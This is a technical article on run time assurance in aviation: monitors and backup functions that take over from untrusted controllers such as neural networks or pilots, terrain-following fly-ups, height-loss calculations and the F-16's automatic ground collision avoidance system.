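# What an aircraft does after its AI fails: backup manoeuvres, recovery trajectories and flight with reduced performance

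## How a backup function is built into an aircraft

Run time assurance is a way to keep an aircraft safe while software that nobody has proved correct is flying it. A simpler, proven program monitors the flight. If the unproven software is about to bring the aircraft into danger, the monitor switches control to a backup, which flies a safe, conservative manoeuvre such as a climb. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement as a filter between the main controller and the aircraft. The main controller can be a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a person, and much of the flight experience with the method comes from aircraft flown by people.

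Suppose a neural network is steering an unmanned cargo aircraft 150 metres above hilly country at 50 metres per second (about 100 knots). The ground ahead begins to rise, but the network commands a gentle descent. An onboard monitor uses a terrain map to calculate, many times a second, whether a climb started now would clear the hill. It leaves the network in control as long as the climb would clear the hill with enough margin. When that margin runs out, the monitor switches control from the network to the backup function, which levels the wings, raises the nose and climbs. Once the flight path is clear of the hill, the network can resume control. The ground-collision example in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the industry standard for this kind of design, follows the same sequence.

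Four quantities describe the climb. Pitch is the angle of the nose above or below the horizon, and roll is the sideways tilt of the wings. Flight-path angle is the angle at which the aircraft travels up or down. It can differ from pitch, because a slow aircraft can hold its nose high and still sink. At 50 metres per second, an upward flight-path angle of 6 degrees gains about 5 metres of height every second. Load factor is lift divided by weight, stated in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight and 2 g when the wings carry twice the aircraft's weight. Extra lift bends the flight path in the direction the lift points, and at 60 degrees of roll only half the lift acts upward, so the backup levels the wings before it pulls up.

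AI pilots already fly real jets under this kind of protection. In September 2023, the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, took part in a dogfight between an AI and a human pilot. In later tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, its AI agent also locked onto the targets, which human operators had done before. One of the safety pilots told The Air Current that the aircraft's "safety trips" protect it "very, very well". *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which supplied AI agents, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) among the criteria for breaking off. These flights are weak evidence about a pilotless aircraft among hills, because that minimum is far above 150 metres and a safety pilot was there to take over.

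### Why the usual proof fails for a learned component

In conventional certification, engineers write down what a function must do, divide that into requirements, write code for each one, and show the authority that the code traces back to the requirements. With a learned model, the machine develops the low-level design during training, and nobody can trace that design directly to a functional need, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, adds that such systems may be sensitive to changes in data quality or operating context.

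Testing alone does not solve this problem. Commercial aviation limits the most serious failures to a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Mathematical proof works better, but only on small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tools for it. Reluplex, the first solver built for deep neural networks, proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. In a later comparison of methods, none was both complete and scalable.

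Christensen and colleagues have a remedy for the special case in which a full table of correct answers exists. The table for their collision-avoidance system is too big for the memory of an aircraft computer, so they train a network to reproduce at least 97 per cent of it. They then check the network against every entry and store the correct answers for those it gets wrong in a small table that overrides the network. The output is then correct for every entry in the full table. The method does not work for steering a cargo aircraft through hill country, because no such table exists for that task.

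The first issue of the planned standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to level C on aviation's assurance scale. The top level, A, is for functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe. *WG-114*, the page of the responsible EUROCAE working group, still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is due in mid-2027.

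With run time assurance, engineers verify the parts around the neural network instead of the network itself. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying these parts does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work each time they change the controller. This is the main reason to use run time assurance with a network that developers retrain every few months.

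Published guidance differs on how much assurance the network itself still needs. ASTM wrote its standard for functions that have not gone through accepted assurance, though it warns designers against using the method to compensate for a poor design. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations from NASA, hold that using the method does not reduce the obligation to assure the component. Rough arithmetic supports their view. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails once in 10,000 calls. The aircraft then crashes once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often for a target of one crash in a billion hours. Improving the network can close that gap as well as improving the backup can, and may cost less.

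### The parts of the architecture

The ASTM architecture surrounds one untrusted part with four trusted ones. The untrusted part is the decision component, which steers or plans. ASTM calls it the complex function and sets no limit on its contents. It may be a learned model, a commercial product whose source code only its maker has seen, or a human. In the ground-collision example, it is the pilot, who is licensed but may on rare occasions be disoriented or incapacitated.

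All data for the trusted parts passes through the input manager, which checks that each value is within its valid range. For example, a magnetometer may send its heading as a 32-bit number, which can take values in the billions, so the input manager marks anything outside 0 to 360 degrees as invalid. It also compares measurements with one another and with known models of behaviour. This catches errors that a range check can miss, such as a height reading that jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second. Without these checks, the bad data that caused the network's error could cause errors in the monitor and the backup too.

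The monitor works with two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, is one the aircraft must never cross, such as 30 metres above the terrain for the cargo aircraft. If the aircraft crosses it, the monitor and backup have failed to protect it. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, where the monitor calls the backup. The gap between the two must leave room for the whole recovery, including the time to notice the problem, select and start a backup, and fly the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the need for this gap with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The safe set consists of the states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft within every limit, and the trigger threshold must lie inside that set.

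How often the monitor checks also matters, because the aircraft keeps moving between checks. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a study from NASA's Langley Research Center, used a theorem prover to establish when a switch is safe even if the decision component is a black box. Their proof rule has three conditions:

- The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup could already take over.
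- While the decision component flies under monitoring, the aircraft stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the aircraft is in a state from which the backup works.
- From any such state, the backup keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

One of their examples has two drones flying straight at each other. The backup sidesteps with acceleration A, and the drones must stay more than a distance D apart, either along the track or across it. If each flies at up to speed V and the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, the sidestep must begin while the gap is still larger than

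D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

The square root is the time the sidestep takes. With D at 50 metres, A at 4 metres per second squared and V at 20 metres per second, a monitor that checks every half second needs a gap of 270 metres, and one that checks every two seconds needs 330 metres.

The switch is the simplest part. Only the monitor controls it, and it passes on the output of exactly one source at a time. The designer must also make sure that changing sources causes no harmful jolt, since the network may be commanding nose-down when the backup commands nose-up.

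The last component is the backup function, which ASTM calls the recovery function. It accepts only data that the input manager has passed, and its output must be ready the moment the function is selected. An aircraft may have several backups, in which case the monitor needs a fixed order of priority and must be able to switch between them. After a backup takes over, the aircraft may come back inside the threshold and return to the decision component's control, or it may stay under the backup's control between the threshold and the bounds. ASTM counts both as safe operation.

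A person can also serve as a backup. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), written by members of the group that revised the standard, describes an autopilot for light aircraft that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over. The pilot backs up that function and can disengage the autopilot or simply take the yoke.

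### Watching the component or watching the aircraft

ASTM lets the monitor observe the decision component's output, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both. The choice affects how early the monitor can act and how much information it needs.

A monitor that watches the aircraft compares position, speed and height with the limits, so it can work without any information about the network. It catches a dangerous descent whether the cause is the network, a jammed control surface or a downdraught, but it detects a bad command only after the aircraft has begun to respond. A monitor that watches the component can stop the command before any control surface moves, but somebody has to define bad commands beforehand, and the definition has to account for the situation, since a 5-degree descent that is routine at 2,000 metres may be fatal at 150. Brat and Pai also include the component's inputs and internal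 states among the things to watch, so that a monitor could react to a camera image unlike anything in the intended operating conditions before the network produces a command.

Either way, the monitor has to be simple enough to verify, which is difficult when the hard part of the task is perception. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for cars. A monitor that reads laser reflections in falling snow must distinguish snowflakes from obstacles. If it uses sophisticated software to do this, nobody can verify it, but a crude rule will either brake for snow or miss a motorcycle. In aircraft, the difficulty depends on what the monitor has to detect. The cargo aircraft's monitor can look up the hill in a stored map, which takes little perception. A monitor that has to recognise another aircraft or a vehicle on the runway from a camera image is as hard to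 verify as the car's.

### Where the decision component may operate

ASTM's coverage rule limits where the decision component may fly at all. The designer first sets out every condition in which the aircraft is expected to operate. For each backup, the designer then works out the set of points where it provably keeps the aircraft safe, and for each monitor the set where it provably detects misbehaviour. With B for the backups' sets and M for the monitors', the coverage is

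(B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

that is, all points where at least one backup works and at least one monitor works. Outside this set, ASTM does not allow the system's use.

Suppose the cargo aircraft is heavily loaded and can climb at no more than 6 degrees. It flies up a valley 400 metres wide towards a ridge that stands 600 metres above it and 4 kilometres ahead. The monitor has a perfect map and detects the ridge, but the backup climb gains only 420 metres over that distance, so the aircraft would hit the slope 180 metres below the top. It cannot turn round either, because a half-circle at 50 metres per second and 45 degrees of roll, the most this backup may use, is about 510 metres wide. Since the backup could not recover the aircraft, the network is not allowed to fly there, however well it has performed so far.

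The designer can then forbid the spot, which at this height and weight means keeping the network about 5.7 kilometres from the ridge, plus a margin. Alternatively, the designer can extend the coverage by adding a backup that turns at 60 degrees of roll. This turn needs only about 295 metres of width, but it puts 2 g on the wings and raises the stalling speed. There can also be a gap where a backup would work but nothing triggers it. For example, the climb would easily clear a new radio mast, but if the mast is missing from the map, no monitor will trigger the climb.

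Read literally, the formula is slightly too loose. It would count a point as covered even if the only monitor working there guarded a geofence (a boundary on the map) and the only working backup was a climb away from terrain. Nagarajan and colleagues' wording is stricter and requires that the monitor be able to trigger a suitable backup. Designers should therefore check each monitor's set together with the set for the backup it triggers.

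### From Simplex to the current standard

The idea came from control engineering. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Seto and co-workers proposed the Simplex architecture in a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run, and Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex runs two controllers side by side, one built for performance and one built conservatively for reliability. The designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the reliable controller can always keep the system safe, and control switches between the two controllers at its boundary. Jackson and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as an example in service. It runs a complex main controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, and neither controller needs machine learning.

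The US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the name "run time assurance" to this framework in 2013. A 2015 study added several backups within one system and several levels of control, from stabilising a single aircraft to planning for a fleet. ASTM published the first edition of the standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, in 2017. The second edition, F3269-21, appeared in November 2021 and added arrangements with several monitors. ASTM removed the words "flight" and "unmanned" from the title, since the method can also guard an engine controller or a sensor system. It lists the 2021 edition as active and the 2017 edition as historical. Most of the worked examples in F3269-21 still concern unmanned or light aircraft.

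### What a system does when it fails

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) notes that the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on architecture for safety. Terms for failure are also used loosely. ASTM, for example, uses "fail safe" and "fail functional" without defining either, so four terms need fixed meanings here.

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a state that does no harm, even if that means abandoning its task. In ALAADy, a German study of low-flying cargo drones that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. Failing safe is easier for a train, which can stop on the track, than for an aircraft, which must still fly somewhere and land after climbing to avoid a hill.

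When a fail-passive system fails, it stops acting without disturbing the flight path, and something else must take over. For example, a fail-passive automatic landing system disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim and on its approach. The pilot then lands or climbs away. In a pilotless aircraft, another function on board has to take over.

A fail-operational system completes its task without outside help. Airliners that land in very thick fog carry redundant autopilot channels, so that if one fails shortly before touchdown, the others finish the landing.

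Graceful degradation means losing capability in planned steps instead of all at once. After certain failures, an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner drops from its normal control law to an alternate law with fewer automatic protections, and after further failures to a direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the sidestick directly. Brat and Pai likewise allow a backup function to deliver less than the component it replaces, provided that the reduced performance is safe.

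## Climbing away from the ground: how the manoeuvre works

Military aircraft flew automatic climbs in response to detected faults more than half a century before an AI pilot flew a dogfight. Terrain-following radar let bombers such as the F-111 and the Tornado fly about 60 metres (200 feet) above the ground at night and in cloud, too low for most enemy radar to detect. The radar scanned the ground ahead, a computer turned the ground profile into climb and dive commands, and the autopilot flew them. A fault anywhere in that chain could crash the aircraft into a hillside within seconds, so the designers added a fly-up, an automatic pull-up away from the ground. The computer did not use machine learning, but it served as the decision component, and the fly-up was its backup function.

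### What set off a fly-up, and what it cost

The F-111E had three triggers for flying up, according to MiGFlug's *Terrain-Following Radar* (2026), an enthusiast site's summary of the flight manual. The aircraft flew up if its radar altimeter, which measures height straight down, read less than 68 per cent of the height the crew had set, or 136 feet (41 metres) at the lowest setting of 200 feet. It also flew up if an input such as roll angle or air data lost the signal that marked it as valid, or if the system found an internal fault. The F-111E therefore monitored both the aircraft, through the first trigger, and the component, through the other two. The B-1 bomber used the same basic concept. Its test team reported in AGARD's *Guidance and Control Design Considerations for Low-Altitude and Terminal-Area Flight* (1978), the proceedings of a NATO symposium, that the B-1 pulled up at maximum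 g when it sank a given percentage below its set height.

In the AGARD volume, D. Sweeting of Marconi-Elliott Avionic Systems describes how the radar itself is checked. A small horn in the tip of the nose cone feeds a weak signal into the antenna at the top of each scan to test the antenna and receiver, and a power monitor checks the transmitter at every pulse. Other data, such as pitch angle, must come from at least two sources. If two sources disagree, the computer can detect that one has failed but may not be able to identify which, so it orders a fly-up. With more redundancy, the aircraft can carry on after a failure. Systems that were only fail-passive therefore relied on the fly-up, which had to be automatic because a pilot at these heights has half a second or less to react.

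A fly-up also depends on detecting the fault. Sweeting calculated that a basic terrain-following system would suffer an undetected failure about once in 8,200 flight hours, against a goal of once in 100,000, even though self-tests already caught about 98 per cent of failures in the most critical units. Adding a second computing channel, a pair of better inertial sensors and a laser rangefinder to cross-check the radar would extend the calculated interval to 148,000 hours, but no suitable laser existed yet. The fly-up also needs working controls, so Sweeting required the actuators that move the control surfaces to keep their full performance after one failure, and preferably after two.

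The F-111E's fly-up was violent. According to MiGFlug, it began with a pull of up to 3.8 g and took the aircraft to its limit pitch angle in about two seconds, with the stick centred and the pitch trim disabled. A switch let the crew set how roughly the aircraft followed the ground in normal operation, but it had no effect on the fly-up.

In a test flight over the Gulf of Mexico, the fly-up responded to a wrong command rather than a broken part. *F-16 E/F Automatic Terrain Following Development* (Flynn, 2009), a Lockheed Martin test pilot's account, describes an F-16 flying automatically at 600 knots, 100 feet above flat calm water. Smooth water returns very little radar energy, and one complete scan had produced no measurements while the next had so far produced only a few, at short range. A software flaw combined the two into a false ground profile, and the radar commanded a full push-over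 towards the sea. The clearance warning came at 84 feet, and the aircraft pulled 4 g, reaching a lowest point of 40 feet. The fault appeared near the end of a long test programme with excellent results over every type of terrain. Every part of the radar was working as built, so self-tests would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason for a monitor to measure the aircraft's height as well.

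A fly-up lifted a bomber out from behind the hills and exposed it to the radars it was flying low to avoid. In the AGARD volume, A. F. Barfield of the US Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory proposed a limit for ordinary overshoots. In at least 95 per cent of peak crossings, the aircraft should spend less time too high than an air-defence site needs to react. Barfield also warned that needless fly-ups reduced an aircraft's chances of surviving in wartime. In civil airspace, the equivalent risk is climbing into other traffic.

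Crews could also override the system. In November 1992 a B-1B hit a ridge in Texas about 300 feet below the crest, killing all four people on board. MiGFlug reports that the system had generated a fly-up thirteen seconds before impact and that the crew interrupted it. The site suggests that crews may override the system because many unnecessary fly-ups have eroded their trust in it, but it cites no finding that this crew did so for that reason.

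### The phases of the climb

The aircraft loses height in the first four of the manoeuvre's six phases. The detection delay lasts from when the flight path becomes dangerous until the control surfaces start to move. It includes the interval between the monitor's checks, any repeat measurements to confirm the fault, and the switch to the backup. The aircraft continues on its old path during the delay.

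The aircraft then rolls to wings level before pulling up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in the automatic ground collision avoidance of today's fighters. The order matters most when an aircraft has rolled past 90 degrees, because pulling first would take it towards the ground.

The load factor then takes a second or so to build up, as the tail pushes the nose up, the wings meet the air at a larger angle, and lift grows. A steady rise in load factor changes the flight path by nearly the same amount as a sudden rise halfway through the build-up. A designer can therefore count half the build-up time as extra delay.

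During the pull-up arc, the flight path curves upward. The aircraft is at its lowest point when the path becomes level, and the height lost by then determines whether it hits the ground. The path keeps curving until it reaches the intended climb angle. The load factor then falls back to about 1 g, and engine thrust sustains the climb.

The level-off is gentler than the pull-up. Quinlivan and Westerholt (1966), in *Investigation of Flight Control Requirements for Terrain Following*, a General Electric study for the US Air Force, worked with unequal limits for pulling up and pushing over. One reason for a weak push-over is that radar receives no echo from behind a crest, so an aircraft that dives steeply over the top may meet a second hill that it has not mapped. At constant speed V, levelling off from a climb at angle γ with a load factor n below cos γ adds

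(V²/g)·ln[(1 − n)/(cos γ − n)]

to the height, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. An aircraft climbing at 20 degrees and 200 metres per second that pushes over to 0.5 g gains another 520 metres and takes about 15 seconds to do it. One false alarm could therefore put a bomber more than half a kilometre above its hiding place. Getting down again is a problem too. Sweeting calls this the main operational defect of simple low-flying systems without forward-looking radar: once the aircraft has climbed into cloud to avoid an obstacle, it has no safe way back to its old height.

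### How much height the pull-up costs

The height lost can be calculated with a few simplifying assumptions. The speed V is constant and the air is still. For t seconds the aircraft continues in a straight dive at angle γ below the horizon. By then its wings are level, and its load factor rises instantly to n and stays there.

During the delay the aircraft sinks at V·sin γ, so it loses V·t·sin γ. In the arc, lift of n times the weight acts at right angles to the flight path. Part of the weight, in the proportion cos γ, pulls the other way. The difference bends the path upward, and the dive angle changes at the rate

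dγ/dt = −g(n − cos γ)/V.

The aircraft is still sinking at V·sin γ. Dividing the sink rate by the rate at which the dive flattens gives the height lost for each small reduction in angle:

V²·sin γ / [g(n − cos γ)].

Adding this up from the initial dive angle to level flight gives a logarithm, because sin γ is the derivative of n − cos γ. The total height lost is

V·t·sin γ + (V²/g)·ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

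The load factor must be greater than 1, because at exactly 1 g the wings can never bring the path fully back to level. The table gives the formula's results for three dives.

| Speed | Dive angle | Load factor | Delay | Lost in the delay | Lost in the arc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 20° | 5 g | 1 s | 68 m | 61 m | about 130 m |
| 100 m/s | 10° | 2 g | 2 s | 35 m | 15 m | about 50 m |
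| 250 m/s | 60° | 5 g | 1 s | 217 m | 750 m | about 970 m |

In a shallow dive, the aircraft loses more height during the delay than during the arc, because the loss in the delay grows roughly in proportion to the dive angle, while the loss in the arc grows with its square. The two losses are equal at an angle of about 2g(n − 1)t/V radians, which is about 22 degrees for the speed, load factor and delay in the first row, and 18 degrees for those in the third.

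Whether a quicker reaction or a harder pull saves more height depends on how steep the dive is. In the 20-degree dive, reacting half a second sooner saves 34 metres, while pulling 6 g instead of 5 saves only 12. In the 60-degree dive, the extra g saves 143 metres and the quicker reaction saves 108. A backup for an aircraft that never dives steeply therefore gains more from a fast monitor than from a hard pull.

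The formula also shows why a fixed trigger height is not enough. An F-111 at its 200-foot setting flies up with 41 metres left. At 250 metres per second, with a pull of 3.8 g and a delay of one second, it loses about 30 metres in a 5-degree dive and survives, but in a 10-degree dive it loses 78 metres and hits the ground. Barfield therefore recommended triggering the fly-up on a predicted loss of clearance as well as on a hardware failure, with the prediction based on present height, vertical speed and acceleration. D. A. Whittle reached a similar view in the AGARD volume from a list of twelve Royal Air Force losses between 1970 and 1977. In four of them, the pilot would almost certainly have needed a prediction of height loss to get enough warning, and a simple low-height alarm might have been enough in the rest. The official causes were "unknown", so Whittle's assessment is an informed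 guess.

Whittle's own formula uses the same delay term but treats the arc as part of a circle, with a height loss of V²(1 − cos γ)/[g(n − cos γ)]. In the 20-degree dive it agrees with the logarithmic formula to within a metre. In the 60-degree dive it gives 708 metres instead of 750, which is dangerous because it underestimates the height lost. For an actual monitor, Whittle preferred a curve fitted to the pull-out performance of the particular aircraft.

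Rolling upright can lose as much height as the rest of the recovery. Suppose the aircraft in the second row, diving at 10 degrees, is also banked at 60 degrees and can roll at 20 degrees per second. The roll takes three seconds, in which the aircraft sinks another 52 metres. If the wings produce only 1 g of lift during the roll, too little of it points upward to hold the dive angle steady. The dive steepens by nearly 3 degrees, which adds a further 20 metres. The total height loss rises from 50 metres to more than 120. A fighter that rolls at 120 degrees per second could roll upright from the same bank in half a second.

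The formula can be roughly compared with a real recovery, that of the F-16 over the Gulf. Flynn notes that the push-over was limited to a change of 0.6 g per second. At that rate, the fall from 100 to 84 feet would take about 1.7 seconds and leave the aircraft descending at about 1.6 degrees, with almost no lift on its wings. A 4 g arc from that angle would lose little more than a metre. The aircraft lost another 13 metres, so nearly all of the loss came from the reaction time and the build-up from about 0 g to 4 g. For recoveries this close to the ground, a designer who uses the formula has to choose a generous value for t, because it must cover everything that happens before the aircraft reaches the full load factor.

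### What limits the climb

The stall sets the first limit. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so the highest available load factor is (V/Vₛ)², where Vₛ is the stalling speed in level flight at the same weight. A pull of 2 g needs at least 1.41 times the stalling speed, and 5 g needs 2.24 times. A heavier aircraft stalls at a higher speed. If the aircraft in the second row could just reach 2 g, adding 10 per cent to its weight would reduce that to 1.82 g, and its arc would take 22 per cent more height. Whittle designed the monitor for the heaviest case and accepted that a light aircraft would sometimes get its warning early.

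At high speed the wings could produce more lift than the structure can bear, so structural strength limits the manoeuvre. Designers build airliners for manoeuvres of up to 2.5 g and fighters for about 9 g. At these speeds, extra weight makes little difference to the height lost as long as the permitted load factor stays the same.

Thrust limits the sustained climb. At constant speed, the sine of the climb angle equals thrust minus drag, divided by weight. Climbing at 6 degrees takes spare thrust of about 10 per cent of the aircraft's weight, and climbing at 20 degrees takes 34 per cent. An aircraft can briefly climb more steeply by trading speed for height. A jet that slows from 200 to 150 metres per second can gain about 890 metres if thrust balances drag. The cargo drone from the earlier examples gains only 46 metres by slowing from 50 to 40 metres per second. An aircraft can make this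 trade only once, and doing so brings it closer to its stalling speed.

Speed also changes during the pull-up. The part of drag that comes from producing lift grows with the square of the load factor, so at 5 g it is 25 times as large as in level flight at the same speed. An aircraft that loses 10 per cent of its speed loses 19 per cent of its available load factor while it still needs to pull up. In a steep dive, gravity instead adds speed, which widens the arc. If thrust balanced drag throughout the 60-degree dive, the aircraft would reach about 290 metres per second and lose some 1,120 metres of height instead of 970. Whittle likewise found that the engine setting mattered only at high speed and large dive angles. A backup for steep dives therefore has to control both the tail and the throttle, closing the throttle on the way down and opening it for the climb.

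The last limit is that the ground may rise faster than the aircraft can climb, as with the loaded cargo drone and the ridge. If that drone started its 6-degree climb 150 metres above the foot of an 8-degree slope, it would lose about 35 metres of clearance with every kilometre and hit the slope after a little over 4 kilometres, however quickly the backup reacted. Trading its spare speed for height would carry it only about 1.3 kilometres further.

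For the same reason, a climb has to begin well before the hill. Quinlivan and Westerholt observe that an aircraft with unlimited acceleration could correct its height from moment to moment. Because acceleration is limited, the controller has to know the terrain ahead in considerable detail. Without that knowledge, an aircraft can fly too low even over gentle slopes. Over surfaces that return little radar energy, such as a dry lake bed, the F-111 followed its radar altimeter alone. According to MiGFlug, it then flew 87 feet below its set height for every degree of upward slope. At the 200-foot setting, a slope of less than 1 degree was enough to bring it down to the fly-up height.

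An MC-130H, a four-engined transport of the US Air Force, met several of these limits at once in Albania in March 2005. The crew missed the point at which they should have started climbing towards a 5,500-foot saddle between mountains. When they switched on the terrain-following system, it immediately gave an obstacle warning, but the aircraft no longer had the speed or thrust to climb clear. It stalled about 200 feet above the terrain, and all nine people on board died. The accident board attributed the crash to the crew's loss of situational awareness, which had put the aircraft in a "low energy climb situation" among the mountains.

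## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters and light aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against pilot error, unlike the fly-ups on low-flying bombers, which guarded mainly against faulty equipment. US Air Force F-16s have carried Auto GCAS since 2014, and it is the best-documented automatic recovery in service. When a pilot is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixated on a target, the system takes over, pulls up and returns control.

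Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as run time assurance with a human as the main controller. The monitor uses the aircraft's position, its motion and a terrain map, so most of the design would suit an AI pilot too. The system's service record is harder to apply to an AI pilot, because it depends on what people do before and after a takeover. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who faints from high g is unconscious for about 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. The pilot can then fly home, whereas a neural network that dived at a hillside because of a flaw in its training may do so again as soon as it regains control. A pilotless aircraft also has nobody to cancel a needless pull-up, as a human pilot can.

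### From terrain map to pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital elevation map of the area. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine how the system works from there. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors locate the aircraft on the map. The software scans the map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment.

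The recovery starts when this predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Fabara's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, a US Air Force graphic. By then, converging chevrons have appeared on the pilot's head-up display and an audible warning has sounded. The autopilot rolls the aircraft abruptly upright, pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, and releases the controls.

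The pilot can end the recovery at any time, or pull harder. In the first rescue, in November 2014, the pilot was making a steep strafing attack and pulled harder than the system did, reaching 7 g. Air Force Magazine reports that the aircraft recovered 1,680 feet (about 510 metres) above the ground, some 1,300 feet higher than it would have without the pilot's input. However, the same article gives a height of just over 500 feet elsewhere, so the benefit of that input is uncertain.

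The F-22 has a simpler version that uses the same recovery manoeuvres but triggers them at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. As with the F-111's trigger height, an altitude high enough for recovery from a steep dive interferes with low flying.

### Why the takeover comes so late

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm. It must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not interfere with low-level missions, ground attacks, air combat or close formation flying. Third, it must prevent collisions.

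This order makes sense for a safety system because an F-16 is about to hit the ground for only a tiny part of its flying life, while the software runs all the time. A fault that threw the aircraft about could kill a pilot at any point in a flight, but the recovery is needed only in those rare moments.

Non-interference ranks second because pilots switch off systems that bother them. Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force had put six warning systems on the F-16, and Burns found that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or turned them off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations (unneeded takeovers) and on fly-ups that resembled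 what the pilots would have done themselves.

Burns's team had pilots dive at the ground from many angles to find when the automatic system should take over. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds of available reaction time, which is the time left before even an immediate recovery would fail. The engineers therefore set the takeover at 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, by which point an alert pilot has normally pulled up. In a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, the aircraft sinks 68 metres every second, so the takeover comes with 17 to 55 metres of height to spare.

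Waiting this long requires a strong pull. By the height-loss formula, the aircraft in that dive loses 61 metres during the arc at 5 g and 239 metres at 2 g. If pilots of that aircraft pull 5 g, a backup that pulled only 2 g would have to start 2.6 seconds sooner, while they still had plenty of time to pull up. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a plan for approving such systems on light aircraft, repeats a rule from NASA's earlier studies that the automatic recovery should pull about as hard as a pilot would.

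For an AI pilot, designers would need to replace the 1.5-second figure with a measurement of how late the network pulls up when it is working properly, and repeat that measurement after retraining. Retraining can change how often the backup interrupts safe flying, but not whether the backup can save the aircraft.

### Test results and service record

Development testing ended in autumn 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. That is a strong result for a flight test, but it cannot prove very high reliability. Even if the fly-ups had been a random sample of real emergencies, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 560 fail. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate used in the earlier example of a backup for a neural network, would take about 30,000 fly-ups without a failure.

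The best-known rescue took place over Arizona in May 2016. An F-16 student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe two automatic voice warnings and three increasingly desperate radio calls from the instructor. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and added to the pull. Without the system, the student's pull would probably have come too late, because Auto GCAS takes over with less than a second of margin.

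The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by the system, with the latest rescue in July 2020. The most recent official count that The Aviationist cites, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s. The F-22 has a single seat, so the total would be 16 if all three of its pilots survived. In about 2016 the Air Force predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, but it passed that number within six years of entering service.

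The counts of rescues do not include flying hours or the number of needless fly-ups. The Air Force had a working system in the early 1990s but mistakenly halted the programme on the basis of accident data that also left out flying hours. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, noticed the omission when he reviewed the decision in 2003. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or could not react at all.

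AFRL says the F-35 received the system in 2019, about five years earlier than originally planned. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. The analogue flight control computers on older F-16s had no software to modify, so AFRL designed digital processor cards to add to them.

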